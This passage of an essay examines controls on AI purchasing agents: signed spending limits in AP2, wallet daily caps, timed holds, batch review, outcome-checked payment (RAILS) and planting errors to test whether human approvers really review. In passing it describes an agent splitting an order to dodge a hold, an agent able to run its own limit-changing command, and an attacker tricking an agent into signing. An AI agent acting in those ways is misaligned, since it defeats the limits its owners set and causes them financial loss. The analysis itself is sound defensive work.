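A cancellation window, by contrast, is a contract term for high-value deals, alongside named arbitrators and rules on evidence. It lets a principal cancel a deal, for example after the other side's agent has misstated its position. Reid and colleagues accept that this works "only at human speed". If each challenge takes an hour, a manager would need more than 12 working weeks to contest the repair company's 500 overnight orders.

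Their third proposal, a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, mainly protects the market. Suppose thousands of shopping agents watch the same electricity prices. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and the agents all switch to it. When it raises its price to cope with the demand, they all move to another supplier. A delay would give suppliers and regulators time to respond. But if every agent waits exactly an hour, they will still all switch together. Delays of different lengths would spread the switching out. Principals would gain time to review only if the marketplace also let them cancel during the wait.

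Within a single company, Reid and colleagues want a limit on how much each reviewer handles for each risk level and period. The company would track how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch. If the load passed the limit, the company would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

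A manager who needs two minutes per order can review 30 an hour. If the company limits orders to 24 an hour to keep the queue short, an AI agent that normally sends 60 has to slow to 40% of its speed. The company can avoid this by letting software handle cheap, reversible orders and sending people only the rest. If one order in five needs a person, the manager gets 12 an hour and the agent can run at full speed.

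They do not say how long any of these delays should be, and they note that thresholds for automatic limits are hard to set. Companies also have little data for calibrating those thresholds, since most agent failures go unreported.

### What a signed limit can express

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* shows how much a principal can control by deciding in advance. Google announced the protocol in September 2025, and work on it has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes secure sign-in standards.

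AP2 has two modes. The holiday purchase used the autonomous mode, in which the user signs only the limits. In the human-present mode, the user sees the finished basket and signs for it and the payment. The merchant then checks the signature against the current basket, so an agent cannot add an item after the user signs.

In the autonomous mode, the limits can cover which shops the agent may use and which items it may buy. In one of AP2's examples, the user wants one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with both pairs of shoes fails, and so does one without socks. AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds limits on the amount, total budget, payees, payment methods and payment dates, and specifies whether the agent may reuse the permission.

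None of these limits makes a purchase wait for a person. The date range comes closest, but nobody has to look at the purchase before the date arrives. In AP2's sample data, the user authorises one pair of gold trainers from one shop. The permission lasts an hour, and the agent commits $199 19 seconds after it takes effect. The expiry time limits how long the agent can shop but doesn't give the user time to object.

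AP2 also tells the agent not to present another permission unless a merchant or payment firm has rejected the previous one. This is meant to stop an agent buying several different baskets with one permission. But it relies on the agent, which the specification elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. A limit binds only if something outside the agent enforces it, and here the firm that holds the payment details could do so by refusing to issue a second payment token for the same permission.

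According to AP2, a merchant that is unsure it can meet a vague request may also insist that the user confirm the purchase. A request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for under $1,000 would be a good candidate, because the seller cannot tell how close is close enough. The merchant wants to avoid a chargeback, but it also wants the sale, and a user who is asked to confirm may change their mind.

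Luitel wants users to approve a structured version of the task before an agent starts. For the shirt the user did not want to buy, the limits would let the agent search for 15 minutes but not make a purchase or pass buying power to another agent. AP2 should already stop this purchase at a shop that requires signed permission, because the user never signed one. A shop that accepts the agent's stored login instead would still take the order.

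### Wallets with a daily cap

Wallets for AI agents mostly use a simpler control, a cap on spending over a day. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes the cap in the agent version of its widely used cryptocurrency wallet. The software estimates the value of each transaction before signing it and adds that to the total for the previous 24 hours. If the new total would exceed the owner's limit, the owner has to approve the transaction with a second form of identification.

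MetaMask's total of an agent's spending can be too high or too low. If an agent swaps $10 of one token for a second token, then swaps that for a third, MetaMask counts $20, although the owner still has about $10. An agent with a $100 limit that passed the same $10 back and forth would reach the limit after ten swaps. The total can be too low because it leaves out certain signatures that let another program move tokens later, so an attacker who tricked an agent into signing one might be able to take more than the limit allows. Tracking can also be imprecise for transactions sent by another route.

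The owner can set a new limit when a transaction hits the old one, which is convenient but means deciding when the pressure is greatest. Brazilian banks, by contrast, must wait at least 24 hours before raising a customer's night limit.

WaaP's *Policy Controls*, the documentation of another agent wallet, recommends a cap of $50 a day as a starting point for real money and $500 or more for an agent that trades. At $50 a day, an agent that goes wrong on Friday evening can lose at most $200 by Monday morning, over four calendar days. At $500, it can lose $2,000. The owner can also set the risk level at which the wallet requires approval. By default, it requires approval only for transactions it rates as high risk.

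Owners set these limits in WaaP by typing a command. An owner who lets the agent run commands on the same computer needs to make sure the agent cannot run this one.

### One $600 order under four designs

Suppose the repair company's delegate orders a $600 pump from an approved supplier at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday. The price is fair, but the pump does not fit the customer's boiler.

An instant rule might accept any order of up to $1,000 from an approved supplier. An order for the wrong pump would then go through within seconds, because the rule does not cover compatibility. The company could add a list of acceptable part numbers, as AP2 allows, but somebody would first have to work out which pump is right, which is much of the job the company gave the delegate.

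A hold gives the manager a chance to notice a mistake. A four-hour hold that runs by the clock ends at 6 p.m., an hour after the manager goes home. If it counts only working hours, from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., it ends at 10 a.m. on Wednesday. The notice also has to contain the right facts, because a manager who reads only a part number and a price will probably let the order go, but one who sees the boiler model next to the pump model may spot the mismatch.

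With batched approval, the manager might review all the day's orders at 4 p.m. The pump is one line among 40. At 30 seconds a line, the review takes 20 minutes. Thirty seconds is enough to notice a strange supplier but perhaps not a pump that doesn't fit. One advantage over separate notices is that the list puts two orders for the same pump next to each other. An order placed at 4:05 p.m. waits almost a full day.

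A cap of $1,000 in any 24 hours lets the wrong $600 pump through if the delegate has spent $400 or less in that period. It blocks a second pump within 24 hours, which would bring the total to at least $1,200. But a delegate that kept trying from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday could buy three pumps for $1,800.

| Order | Instant rule | Four-hour hold | Daily batch | $1,000 cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
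| Wrong pump, approved supplier | Goes through | Manager may spot it from a good notice | Manager may miss it among 40 lines | Goes through |
| Right pump, unapproved supplier | Software refuses it | Manager may spot it | Manager will probably spot it | Goes through |
| Same pump ordered twice | Both go through | Manager has to remember the first notice | Manager sees both on one list | Software stops the second |
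| Right pump, needed today | Goes through | Late unless the manager releases it early | Waits until 4 p.m. | Software stops it if the delegate has already spent more than $400 |

The company could combine these designs in four tiers. The delegate might place orders under $50 without telling anyone, notify the manager of orders up to $250, delay orders up to $1,000 and ask before placing anything larger. The pump order would be delayed. A delegate could split a $600 order for 30 valves into three $200 orders to avoid the delay, so the company would still need a cap on the total.

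Price is a crude way to choose the tier. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) ranks actions mainly by how reversible they are. A draft is fully reversible, a trade inside a cancellation window is partly reversible, and a released wire transfer is irreversible. On this approach, a $600 pump with free returns might need less scrutiny than a $100 part cut to size.

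### Paying only after somebody checks the work

All four designs act on the order, but the company learns whether the pump fits only when a mechanic tries to install it. In *RAILS*, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) propose making the final payment depend on that kind of result. They point out that an agent can have valid permission, pay an honest seller and receive exactly what it ordered, but still harm its user by ordering the wrong thing. One of their examples is a procurement agent that reads a specification, decides that a $40,000 part qualifies and releases the money.

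Under RAILS, the parties sign a machine-readable contract that lists the task, the prohibited actions, the tests for success and the weakest kind of evidence that can justify a payment. After the agent acts, the system collects evidence such as receipts and test results. Several checkers, which may include software, AI models and human arbitrators, each return a verdict and state the evidence they relied on. The system then combines the verdicts, giving more weight to those with better evidence, and instructs the payment system to release the payment, refund it or impose a penalty.

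The instruction stays provisional until the evidence is strong enough, the system's confidence passes a threshold, the checkers have resolved any conflicts and the appeal period has ended.

If the repair company's contract required a pump that fits a particular boiler, a checker could compare the part number with the manufacturer's list and order a refund. The delegate's statement that the pump fits might be too weak as evidence to justify payment. But if the contract said only "a pump for under $700", the wrong pump would pass. The company has to write down what it wants, and RAILS helps by turning ordinary language into a contract, though the translation could contain errors.

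The central guarantee is that no significant payment is made on evidence below the agreed minimum. This follows from the rules, so anyone can check it against the specification, but it does not ensure that verdicts are correct. A genuine delivery receipt is strong evidence that the pump arrived but no evidence that it fits.

The arrangement also needs a payment that somebody can still reverse or hold back, so a seller who has shipped the pump would have to wait for the money. At 10% annual interest, waiting two weeks for $600 costs the seller about $2.30, which is small compared with the risk that a checker wrongly rejects the pump. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan present RAILS as a specification, so its effect on losses or disputes is not yet known.

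### Testing whether approval is real

Most of these designs rely on a person at some point, and a company can easily claim that a person approves every order. Hsu and colleagues propose a way to test that claim in a September 2026 working draft for banks and other financial firms. They come from organisations including MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, and Hsu used to head the US regulator of national banks.

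A five-tier scale of agent autonomy runs from software that only makes suggestions to software that acts without approval at the time. In the middle tier, T2, a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect. In the next tier, T3, the agent does the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

An agent counts as T2 only if its settings require approval and its approval log shows that reviewers take time over requests and sometimes edit or reject them. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3 despite that setting. A manager who approved 500 orders in ten minutes, or 1.2 seconds each, would clearly not meet the T2 standard.

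In less obvious cases, logs alone cannot show whether a reviewer is careless, because a careful reviewer of a very good agent also rejects almost nothing. Hsu and colleagues therefore want firms to occasionally insert wrong but harmless proposals, and to block them before they take effect. Anthropic used a similar technique in the experiment where testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

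A firm has to plant a fair number of errors to learn much about a reviewer. If it plants ten a week and requires a reviewer to catch seven, someone who catches 90% of errors on average will pass about 99% of the time, but someone who catches only half will pass about one week in six. If it plants 20 and requires 14, the weaker reviewer will pass about one time in 17. The errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots a book priced at $24 million may still miss a pump that doesn't fit.

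At T3, the firm would measure the handover from agent to person, including how long the person takes to acknowledge the request, how long they take to gain real control and what the agent does in the meantime. If the manager needed 20 minutes to notice an alert and ten more to understand it, an agent that kept placing one $240 order a minute would spend another $7,200.

Hsu and colleagues add that an agent with no approval step may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person, if software blocks anything outside its limits and somebody has tested that the agent stops safely. Their argument applies best to the overnight orders, which a list of approved suppliers would have stopped. Limits do little to prevent the wrong pump from being ordered, because it is within all of them.

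### Does delay destroy the value of an agent?

Reid and colleagues concede that human review of important purchases slows a system down and makes it harder to scale. This drawback matters most when the task depends on speed. AP2's two examples of shopping without the user present are buying shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying concert tickets as soon as they become available. If an agent holds a ticket order for four hours, the concert may sell out. For such purchases, the user has to do the reviewing beforehand, by setting narrow limits.

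Many other purchases can wait. If the supplier's van leaves at 6 p.m., an order placed at 2 p.m. can be held until 5:30 without arriving any later. The company still saves the half hour the manager would have spent looking for the pump, which may be most of what it wanted from the delegate.

A hold with review is worth having when

share of orders that are wrong × chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one × loss avoided > cost of waiting + cost of the reviewer's time

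Suppose 2% of orders are wrong, the manager catches half of those, and returning a wrong pump costs $150 in fees and freight. Review then saves an average of $1.50 per order. A minute of the manager's time at $40 an hour costs 67 cents, so the hold is worthwhile only if the delay costs the company less than 83 cents. If the supplier does not accept returns, the saving rises to $6 and the break-even cost of delay rises to $5.33. For a $24 part with return costs in the same proportion, review saves six cents, about a tenth of the cost of the manager's time.

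On these figures, holds suit expensive or irreversible purchases, and reviewing every small order wastes money. But the formula treats each mistake as separate. If the first wrong order comes from a fault that is about to produce 500 more, catching it is worth far more than $150. A company could therefore review a sample of small orders, or only those that differ from its usual pattern, without delaying them all.

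### Sellers who will not wait

A company can hold an order back before placing it. The seller never knows, and the company takes the risk that the price rises or the stock runs out. It can instead place the order at once with a right to cancel, which moves that risk to the seller. The seller then has to keep a pump on the shelf for a buyer who may not want it, much as an unauthorised deal leaves the other side waiting while the principal decides.

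Sellers can charge for the right to cancel. If buyers cancel 5% of orders and each cancellation costs the seller $20 in delayed or lost sales, that right costs the seller about $1 per order. A seller might accept that cost on a $600 pump. A hotel would refuse it on a room for tonight, because it can't sell that night later.

A seller with plenty of customers may still prefer those who do not ask for the right. This is a good reason to put the clearance period in the marketplace's rules, as Reid and colleagues suggest, so that no buyer loses a sale by having one. But sellers could then move to a competing marketplace that settles immediately. Reid and colleagues expect that fully automated arrangements, being faster and more efficient, may outcompete those that keep a person involved. Voluntary holds are therefore most likely to survive where sellers already accept returns, which is where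 principals need them least.

### Errors inside a batch

A company can make a single wrong item in a batch easier to spot by putting orders that differ from past practice at the top of the list, though this works only for errors that look unusual. Those orders might include a part that the company has never bought or a price well above the last one. If the company had never fitted this pump to this kind of boiler, the order would move from line 23 to line 1.

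The company could also take anything irreversible out of the batch and seek separate approval for it. Hsu and colleagues treat approval of single actions, checkpoints and batches as different controls. A firm could plant errors to measure how much its reviewers miss under each.

An approved batch can also go out of date. In the *ActWithin* example, an attacker could keep using a payment plan that the business had since changed, because the settlement service could not tell which plan was current. Companies should therefore make batch approvals expire soon after granting them.

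### When silence counts as a yes

A hold can weaken the principal's position if nobody responds to it. Because nobody had read the log, the repair company could more easily argue that it had not ratified the 500 overnight orders. If the manager had instead received a notice of each order with a deadline for cancelling, the suppliers could argue that the company knew and chose not to object, although they might not learn about the notices unless the dispute reached court.

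Some designs also allow transactions to become final without review. Under RAILS, a payment can become final when the time for an appeal runs out, whether or not anyone considered appealing. A marketplace clearance period would have the same effect if transactions cleared automatically when it ended.

Refusing orders that nobody answers avoids the problem but also blocks some good orders. The company could instead choose the default by type of order, so that unanswered orders for returnable parts go ahead and those for custom parts lapse. The wrong pump would then be ordered, and the company would return it.

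Records could also distinguish approval from silence. AP2 records whether the user or the agent signed for a basket, but describes no entry for a user who did not answer a notice. With such an entry, the company could at least show that nobody had approved the pump. The company could also agree with its suppliers in advance that an expired hold does not ratify an order outside the delegate's authority. A supplier that accepted this would want some other protection, such as a short deadline for the company to raise the problem.

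### Which designs have results

There is data on how caps and holds performed in earlier uses against card fraud and bank scams, though other changes at the same time obscure their effect. The data cover thieves and their victims, and an AI agent that misunderstands an honest instruction may respond quite differently to the same control.

Approval of single actions has the best evidence involving AI agents, because Anthropic and Yan both tested it in experiments. The evidence on approval of whole plans comes from usage records, and the evidence on shared budgets and limits on changes to a payment plan comes only from simulations.

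The documentation for AP2, MetaMask and WaaP explains the settings but doesn't report how many mistaken purchases they have stopped. No published trials with AI agents have tested the clearance periods, cancellation windows and reviewer limits that Reid and colleagues recommend, and the tests by Hsu and colleagues are still a proposal.

Wallet makers could most easily fill part of this gap, because their software may already record each transaction that exceeds a cap and what the owner does next. They could publish how often owners refuse these transactions and how often they regret approving them.
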